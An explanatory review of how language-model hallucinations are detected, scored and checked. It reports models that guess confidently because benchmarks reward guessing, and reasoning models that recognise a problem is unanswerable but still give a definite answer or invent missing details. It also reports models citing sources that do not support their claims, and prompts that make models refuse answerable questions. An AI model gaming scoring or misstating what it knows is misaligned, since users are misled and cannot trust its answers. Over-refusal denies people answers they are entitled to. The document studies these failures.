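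The more serious weakness is that entropy measures only how much the answers vary. If a model says in all ten runs that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers of "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues found that methods based on consistency have trouble with this type of error. Strong associations with the subject concentrate the model's probability on a few answers, whether or not they are right. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory also predicts confident errors, which repeating the question would not expose either.

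### Detectors that read the network's activity

With access to the weights, a researcher can look for signs of a guess in the vectors inside the network, also called hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small program that converts a vector h into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Each h is one number from the vector. Training on labelled examples sets w and b so that true and false answers get different scores, without changing the language model. The score can then flag a doubtful answer after a single run.

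What the probe learns depends on the labels. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) had the model answer each question several times, then labelled the question "known" if every answer was right and "unknown" if every answer was wrong. The probes predicted these labels accurately, and their accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers. A question that the model gets right only some of the time fits neither label, although a warning might be especially useful there. Other researchers label each answer or statement as true or false, so the resulting probe can easily be mistaken for a truth detector.

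Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports some of the highest scores. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, on four collections of questions and claims. A linear probe on a single middle layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on examples held out from training. More complex probes rarely improved on this by more than 0.01, so a weighted sum of the layer's values worked nearly as well.

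Sampling-based methods scored at most 0.541 in the same study. They might still catch a model's own guesses. One of the collections, FEVER, consists of claims that people wrote, and how much a model's answers vary may have little to do with whether someone else's sentence is true.

### New tasks and new subjects

The held-out examples came from the same collections as the training examples, so a probe could learn shortcuts. Dubanowska and colleagues found such a shortcut in tests on RAGTruth, a dataset of replies that models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators had marked which replies contained hallucinations, in the older sense of statements that the material doesn't support.

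ReDeEP, a leading detector, compares how much a model draws on the supplied text with how much it adds from its weights. For LLaMA-2 7B, the detector's AUROC was 0.73 on the whole dataset, but when each task was measured separately, it was 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for turning structured data into prose.

The overall score was higher because the tasks had different rates of hallucination. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the replies based on structured data, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Without reading the answers, a rule that flags all replies based on structured data and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, almost the same as ReDeEP's. The structured data had a distinctive format, which a probe could recognise perfectly from the model's hidden states.

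A test on genes could have the same flaw. If most of the true claims involve famous genes and most of the false ones involve obscure genes, a detector can score well just by recognising famous genes. Its score would not show whether it can detect false claims about famous genes.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, all five methods fell to about chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression, a simple linear probe, fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task also usually did poorly on the others.

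Changing the wording of test sentences can also lower a detector's accuracy. In 2023, researchers introduced SAPLMA, a detector they believed could identify true statements from a model's hidden states. Its accuracy fell to chance when other researchers added negations to the test sentences, as Dubanowska and colleagues describe.

A more recent detector performs better within each task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the hidden states of a second model, the observer, so it also works on text from commercial models whose weights are secret. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.894 for the whole dataset and 0.859 when averaged over the tasks, so differences between the tasks explain only a small part of the result. The paper makes no claim about medicine, law or finance. The observer's hidden states also don't show what happened inside the model that wrote the reply. The method can help judge whether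 a reply fits the supplied documents, but judging an answer about gene G without any documents is a different problem.

### Truth or familiarity

Aiersilan interprets the signal in the middle layers as a signal of truthfulness. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mostly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Both explanations make the same prediction when a model invents a birthplace for someone it has never read about. They make different predictions when it confidently says that Obama was born in Chicago, because the answer is false but the city really is connected with him.

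To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

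They then tested several detectors on equal numbers of correct answers and errors. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
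| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The page views contain no information about the answer or the network, but they were almost as good as LLaMA's hidden states for identifying unassociated errors. A detector can therefore get a high score on such errors by estimating how well known the subject is. This fits with the features for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

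Associated errors are also too common to ignore. A detector that caught every unassociated error by LLaMA and nothing else would let through 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 false ones, so 29% of the answers that passed would be wrong. Associated errors made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

This result is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the answer depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did, so a detector based on attention to the name was bound to have difficulty telling these errors from correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and offer separate evidence. When they instead corrupted the hidden states at the name or the last token, correct answers and associated errors again responded similarly, while unassociated errors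 were much less affected.

Aiersilan's high scores are compatible with this account if the false items in those four collections were generally less familiar to the models than the true ones. The more informative test uses false answers that are as familiar as the correct ones, and on it the probes scored only 0.57 to 0.69, somewhat better than chance. Hidden states may therefore contain a little information about truth, or the associated errors may involve slightly weaker recall. Cheang and colleagues tested short completions on two small models, not models that write out their reasoning, and hidden states in the largest models may carry more information.

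A probe of this kind would be most useful if gene G is obscure and the model is inventing an answer. It would be much less useful if G is well known and often appears in the literature with disease D, which is also the case a researcher is most likely to ask about. A low-risk score would then show that the model has learned something about G, but not whether G is associated with D.

### Fluent wording

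For readers without any of these tools, an answer's wording is a poor sign of whether it is a guess, because an invented study can have a title, journal and sample size as plausible as a real one's. In Kazei's experiment, even the probabilities the model assigned to its words barely differed between correct and false answers.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar notes that conversational replies address the user's exact question, which makes them seem tailored to it.

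Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Users are less likely to think of this assumption when a reply is conversational, so they are somewhat less cautious. The study is more about tone than grammar or technical polish, but fact-checkers face a similar problem, because developers can change a chatbot's tone without changing the information it has about gene G. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for verifying a chatbot's information can make users more sceptical.

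## How to get a model to say that it does not know

Users would not have to detect a model's guesses if it said "I don't know" instead of guessing. Post-training can make a model say this more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train it that way. Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 points for anything else. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can choose among 365 dates, one of which is correct. The probabilities it assigns to the dates add up to 1, so at least one date has a probability p greater than 0. The expected score for answering with that date is

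p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score even if the chance of being right is only 1/365. This proof works for any question with a finite number of possible answers, if at least one earns the point. It doesn't depend on how the model finds its answers, so it also applies to models that can search the web.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it also gave slightly fewer correct answers. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

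### How common this grading is

In their 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers checked how ten influential benchmarks score the answer "I don't know". Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| How the benchmark scores a reply | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
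|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or comparison with a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Check that the reply follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Tests of the submitted code | SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

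Even WildBench may score a fabricated answer higher than an honest "I don't know". Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

The survey is small, and abstaining makes little sense on some of these tests, such as IFEval, which includes tasks like writing a summary without commas. There are also exceptions outside the headline scores. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error alongside accuracy, and HELM's full collection includes some questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer.

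### A penalty for wrong answers

The researchers' remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is then better than abstaining if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than the target.

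| Target t | Penalty | Expected score if p = 60% | If p = 80% | If p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The paper's first version gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of L corresponds to a threshold of L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to about 67%. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 uses 3. It also describes an equivalent rule with no negative scores, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0.

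Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE exam, earlier versions of the American SAT, and tests of hallucination. But most of those hallucination tests didn't state the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an open rubric. Without a stated rule, a model has no basis for choosing whether to guess, as in an exam with no penalty, or to abstain when unsure, as a careful assistant would.

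Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 70 wrong, while another gets 28 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 52. The first has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −40 and the second scores 8. With a penalty of 9, they score −600 and −152, so both would score higher by abstaining on every question. A model that accounts for the stated penalty should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, and researchers can test this by asking the same questions with different penalties.

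### Confidence targets for yes-or-no questions

With a target of 0.5, a model never does better by abstaining on "Is gene G associated with disease D?", because either "yes" or "no" always has a probability of at least 50%. With a target of 0.9, it should say "yes" if it puts the probability of an association above 90%, "no" if it puts it below 10%, and otherwise abstain.

Even this doesn't reveal whether the model has any information about the pair. If all it has learned is that 5% of the 1,000 candidate claims are true, its best answer to each is still "no". Abstaining would be better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above 0.95/0.05 = 19.

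The researcher would then not know whether a "no" was based on a large negative study or only on how rare associations are. The researcher could ask separately whether the model has specific information about the pair, but that answer may also be wrong.

### Objections to the incentive account

OpenAI's researchers argue that the problem will not disappear as models improve or learn to search, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as a request for a birthday that nobody has published. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

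Another response is to create better tests of hallucination. The researchers think this would have little effect while the best-known benchmarks reward guessing. They compare hallucination with a model's overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers a model's score on most of them. They therefore want to add confidence targets to existing benchmarks.

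The target is somewhat arbitrary because the harm from an error depends on the situation. A made-up meaning for an acronym usually matters less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. The researchers argue that a test can still be objective if it states its target openly. They also acknowledge that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a reply can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask for clarification, and some errors are worse than others.

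Even with an open rubric, the model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer at a confidence target of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The penalty lowers the model's test score, but a user who adds the same instruction to a prompt will still receive the wrong answers.

The proof also shows only which behavior earns the highest score, not how much benchmark scores influence the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores throughout development, including to select data and training methods. But GPT-5-mini shows that a company can still release a model that abstains often. Measuring abstention before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards would provide better evidence.

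### AbstentionBench and the effect of training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison as part of a larger test of 20 models. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out necessary details. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram doesn't state the dog's weight.

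The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Pointing out a false premise or expressing uncertainty also counted as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies, and it classified 88% of a sample correctly.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had about the same average recall, so size made little difference. Higher accuracy didn't reliably help either, since more accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

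The researchers examined the effect of training using Tülu 3, a series of models with a public version from each stage of post-training. The first two stages, training on example replies and then on preferences between replies, increased abstention for most types of question. The last stage used reinforcement learning to reward replies that passed a check by a program, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was correct. Abstention fell during this stage, as the incentive account predicts.

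The first stage had already sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing details, so right-or-wrong rewards can't explain all of the failures. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too few such questions.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, where such training usually helps most. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made up what was missing.

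Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it became no better at abstaining on one set of maths problems and worse at it on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models' reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

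A user might therefore look for doubts in the written reasoning. But counting those doubts as abstentions also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to question its own work.

These results come from older models and only two direct comparisons of reasoning training, so they may not apply to current systems. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, "especially when reasoning", though it still hallucinates. Reasoning training may reduce abstention only when its rewards treat a wrong answer the same as no answer.

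### What developers and users can try

The easiest method is to tell the model that it may abstain, but this isn't always enough. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai even though OpenAI's researchers had told it to respond only "if you know".

Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a system prompt that described when a model shouldn't answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant drop in precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The researchers don't expect the prompt to fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

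A model can refuse more questions it could have answered even when its precision stays the same. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. A model abstains on 50 of the unanswerable ones, and its precision is 90%, meaning that 90% of its abstentions are on unanswerable questions. It therefore also refuses about 6 answerable ones. If the prompt increases correct abstentions from 50 to 80 and precision stays at 90%, the model refuses about 9 answerable questions.

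Another method has a model abstain when its own answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then checked whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained.

This reduced errors for all four models, but also reduced the number of correct answers. The method needs three calls to the model instead of one and can't catch an error that the model makes both times. A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues report that open rubrics give developers a reason to adopt it.

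Developers can also apply error penalties during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a certain type of question correctly. If it gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining, guessing scores 0.1 on average, so training encourages guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average. Abstaining still scores 0, so training encourages the model to abstain.

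If the model knows its chance of being right, it is easy to calculate how many correct answers are lost when it abstains. If it has a 70% chance on each of ten questions and the target is 75%, it abstains on all ten. On average, this avoids three wrong answers but loses seven correct ones. The tradeoff is worse if the model estimates its accuracy poorly, because it also declines questions that it would almost certainly get right.

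Alternatively, a developer can reward accurate statements of confidence, for instance by subtracting the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. If the model states a confidence q and has a chance p of being right, the expected deduction is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected squared error of a stated probability q is smallest when q equals p, the answer's actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average squared error of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33. The model can then keep answering, and the user can decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

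Developers can fine-tune a model to decline questions it gets wrong, as Meta did with Llama 3. Kazei measured a high abstention rate for Llama 3.2 3B, but only on questions about later events that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate doesn't show how often the model declines questions about facts it knows.

Teaching the model the missing facts carries a different risk. OpenAI's paper cites a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

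### Error rates of recent models

Recent models still differ widely in how often they abstain. The website Live in the Future reports a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers.

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. They can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% correctly, which leaves only 43%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and abstained on about 6%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer and no change in its behavior, it would score about −54 points per 100 questions.

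When Claude Opus 4.7 didn't give the correct answer, it abstained about 64% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. These figures come from a secondary source that gives only rough accuracy figures for Claude and Gemini, so their error rates over all questions are less certain. All three models also have successors.

### Gene questions with no right answer

General knowledge tests may not predict how a model handles questions about genes. For *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) generated more than 540,000 questions from public databases covering over 190,000 human genes, many of them only predicted. When a database had no value for a property of a gene, the correct option was "no right answer". The researchers tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions from the whole benchmark and changed the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a position.

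Questions about gene synonyms and chromosome location tested how well models resisted choosing an unsupported answer. Larger and newer models within a family generally did better. Most models were better at recognising that a gene had no recorded synonym than that it had no recorded location. GPT-4o was the most resistant overall, but did only moderately well on questions that required several correct answers.

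On questions with a correct answer, the models did much worse on genes that few papers mention. Abstaining would be most useful on these genes. Models with extra biomedical training had no consistent advantage over general ones across the benchmark.

"No right answer" is a questionable label for a missing location, because a gene has a location whether or not a database records it. A model that chooses this label may be making an unjustified claim instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The label is also one of the listed choices, so the test doesn't show whether a model would abstain without being offered the chance. And a model that always chose "no right answer" would get a perfect score on these questions and fail all the others.

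None of the questions used to measure this resistance is about whether a gene is associated with a disease. A researcher could test this by mixing settled associations with gene-disease pairs that nobody has studied, preferably involving famous genes, then counting both the fabricated answers and the settled associations that the model declines to judge.

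## How to retrieve sources and check that they support the claim

A model that replies "I don't know" about gene G avoids a false statement, but the researcher still needs an answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can help. When the question arrives, the software searches for documents, adds passages from them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from those passages. For the answer to be grounded, each statement in it must also have a source that exists and supports it.

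A citation doesn't show that a claim is supported, because the cited paper may not exist or may report something else. Looking up the title can expose an invented paper. If the paper exists, someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

### The steps of a grounded check

Suppose a model writes, "Variants of gene G raise the risk of disease D, especially in women, as a 2019 study of 40,000 people showed." The checker first splits this sentence into four claims: variants of G are associated with D, they raise the risk rather than lower it, the effect is larger in women, and a 2019 study of 40,000 people found all this. If the checker judges the sentence as a whole, a source that reports only the association can seem to support the claim about women too.

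Splitting can also remove context that the check needs. "The effect is larger in women" is useless as a search query unless it names the gene and the disease. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models ground their answers, left computer code whole for this reason. A search for a single function can return "not found" because the model defined that function elsewhere in its reply.

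The next step is to write search queries. Many genes have several names, so a query that uses one name can miss papers that use another. If switching to a synonym changes the results a lot, that suggests the first query missed papers. A query copied from the claim may also favour pages that repeat the claim, so it helps to add a query such as "G D no association".

Fan and colleagues built an automated judge for claims about law, research and medicine. A language model writes a search query, receives five results and decides whether they are enough to verify the claim. If not, it revises the query and searches again, for up to five rounds.

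Then the checker has to open the sources. SAFE, an earlier system that many researchers use, reads only the snippets that a search engine displays. A snippet can leave out the table that supports a true claim, or contain ambiguous wording that seems to confirm a false one. The newer judge can download full texts, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round. If the record of a check has only snippets or an abstract, the checker may have missed the relevant part of the paper. A failed download leaves the claim unchecked and doesn't show that it is unsupported.

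A paper is often too long to use whole, so the judge selects passages. It cuts the text into blocks and compares them with the claim using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It keeps the closest blocks, up to about 1,500 words. The closest block isn't always the most informative. The sentence most similar to "G is associated with D" may describe the expected finding in the introduction, while the actual result is in a table that shares few words with the claim. A passage that names both G and D but reports no result is a warning sign.

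The judge then gives two verdicts, one on the reference and one on the content. Under the published instructions, a reference fails if any detail, such as the year, is wrong, and the content fails if the source supports only part of the claim. If the judge can't decide, a language model with its own web search decides instead.

Finally, the checker records the source next to the claim, because a list of references at the end of a reply doesn't show which statement each one is meant to support. Preferably, the checker also includes the exact passage, so that a reader can judge whether it supports the claim without having to search for it.

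To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies about research, which took about 10 hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| New judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Even when the judge had access to full texts, about one in eight of its content verdicts differed from the students'. An automated verdict of "supported" for gene G is therefore worth checking by hand if much depends on it.

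### Whether the source exists

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The search had four steps:

1. Extract the title of each reference and look for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
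2. Use GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Correct badly extracted titles and search again, which left 1.54%.
4. Look up the rest in Google Scholar, and accept a title if it has a clear record there or if several papers cite it.

A real reference can go unmatched because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. These problems existed before chatbots, and the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references in each collection are invented but can't identify which ones.

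| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trends up to August continued. The excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This supports, but doesn't prove, the explanation that language models caused the excess.

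In PubMed Central, the excess amounts to about one reference in 370. Invented references are much more common in unchecked model output. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Authors presumably remove many such citations before submitting a paper.

The invented references that remain are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks can easily miss them. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, checking three at random has a 7.5% chance of finding it.

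Moderators and journals also miss most nonexistent references. An estimated 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation, though moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

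This also makes it harder to check that a paper exists. Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists and match no real publication, so a title in a search index may be an invented one that several authors have copied. The fourth step of the search would have accepted some of these, which is one reason the estimate may be too low. It is safer to open the paper and compare its title, authors, journal and year with the citation.

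Comparing several models' citations can help sort a long list of suggested papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models. When three or more models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. But models suggest highly cited papers more often, so this method may discard a real but little-known study of gene G. A short author list is another clue, because invented references listed only 1.81 authors on average and large genetic studies usually have many more.

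When prompts didn't ask for sources, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Users can apparently avoid invented references by not asking for any, but then they have no cited source to check the claim against.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Models fail the support test much more often. HalluHard measures both kinds of failure with 950 opening questions, 250 each about law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. In all fields except programming, the prompts include an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

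To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of these fields and sampled up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 per field. A claim counted as a hallucination if its reference or its content failed the check. For programming, they checked all 600 replies and counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a package or function that doesn't exist.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
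|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both GPT-5.2 and Claude on research and medicine, but it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on programming.

The results for the research questions show which failures search removed. The last column of the next table gives the share of claims with a valid reference that the source still didn't support, calculated from the separate failure rates and the overall rates above.

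| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Unsupported despite a valid reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

With search, Claude and GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source. But among claims with a valid reference, the source didn't fully support about a quarter of Claude's and half of GPT-5.2's. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

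One reason may be that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they could find a paper's title but not read its findings. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, and Fan and colleagues think this explains why Claude failed less often. If they're right, Claude's lower failure rate is partly due to using sources that are easier to read. For gene G, an encyclopedia article can pass the support test and still be weaker evidence than the original study.

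A true claim fails if the cited source doesn't contain it, and a mostly accurate claim fails if it exaggerates one detail, so Claude's 29.6% failure rate is not the share of its claims that were false. The researchers also designed the questions to be hard. Both models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the rates may be out of date. But content failures were far more common than reference failures in every configuration the researchers tested.

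More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 25.7% at the highest setting, though it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Claude's rate stayed at about 45%, but the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, so a user has more to check.

Failure rates increased over the three turns in every field except programming. This may be partly because a model's earlier replies are part of its input, and it repeats their mistakes. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning reused 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first replies, while Claude reused 10 of 256. It therefore makes sense to check each claim in a new conversation.

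### When the retrieved text does not settle the question

A paper can mention gene G and disease D on every page without establishing whether they are associated. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

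Sufficient text can still be wrong. A flawed study that reports an association between G and D is sufficient for a "yes", even if the association isn't real. Several good, relevant studies can be insufficient if they contradict each other. Someone can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, which makes it useful for new claims. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

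Joren and colleagues then tested how models answer with and without retrieved text. The models abstained less often once they had some.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decrease is desirable, because retrieval often supplies the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. The researchers suggest that any text on the subject may make a model more confident. Even with sufficient text, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, so better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem.

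The best models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or the text filled a gap in what they had learned. On a yes-or-no question, they could also be right by chance. For gene G, a model may retrieve a paper that doesn't settle the question, answer "yes" from its weights, possibly correctly, and cite the paper as support.

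Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, and had the model abstain on those. Of the answers the models still gave, the share that were correct rose by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

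A fact-checker has less reason to keep correct answers that the text doesn't support. It is simpler to ask first whether the passages are enough to determine if G is associated with D, then ask for a verdict if they are or retrieve more if they aren't. The models in this experiment date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

### A separate step that rejects unsupported claims

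A model can be too quick to accept an answer it proposed. *ANCHOR-RE*, which extracts relations from biomedical sentences, therefore uses separate components to propose and accept answers. The Decider proposes a relation between two names in a sentence, and the Verifier can only keep or reject it.

The Verifier uses rules based on the Decider's earlier mistakes. The researchers ran the Decider on labelled training sentences and collected cases where it had reported a relation that the sentence didn't state. GPT-5 mini then turned these cases into general rules and revised the rules that were likely to reject correct relations.

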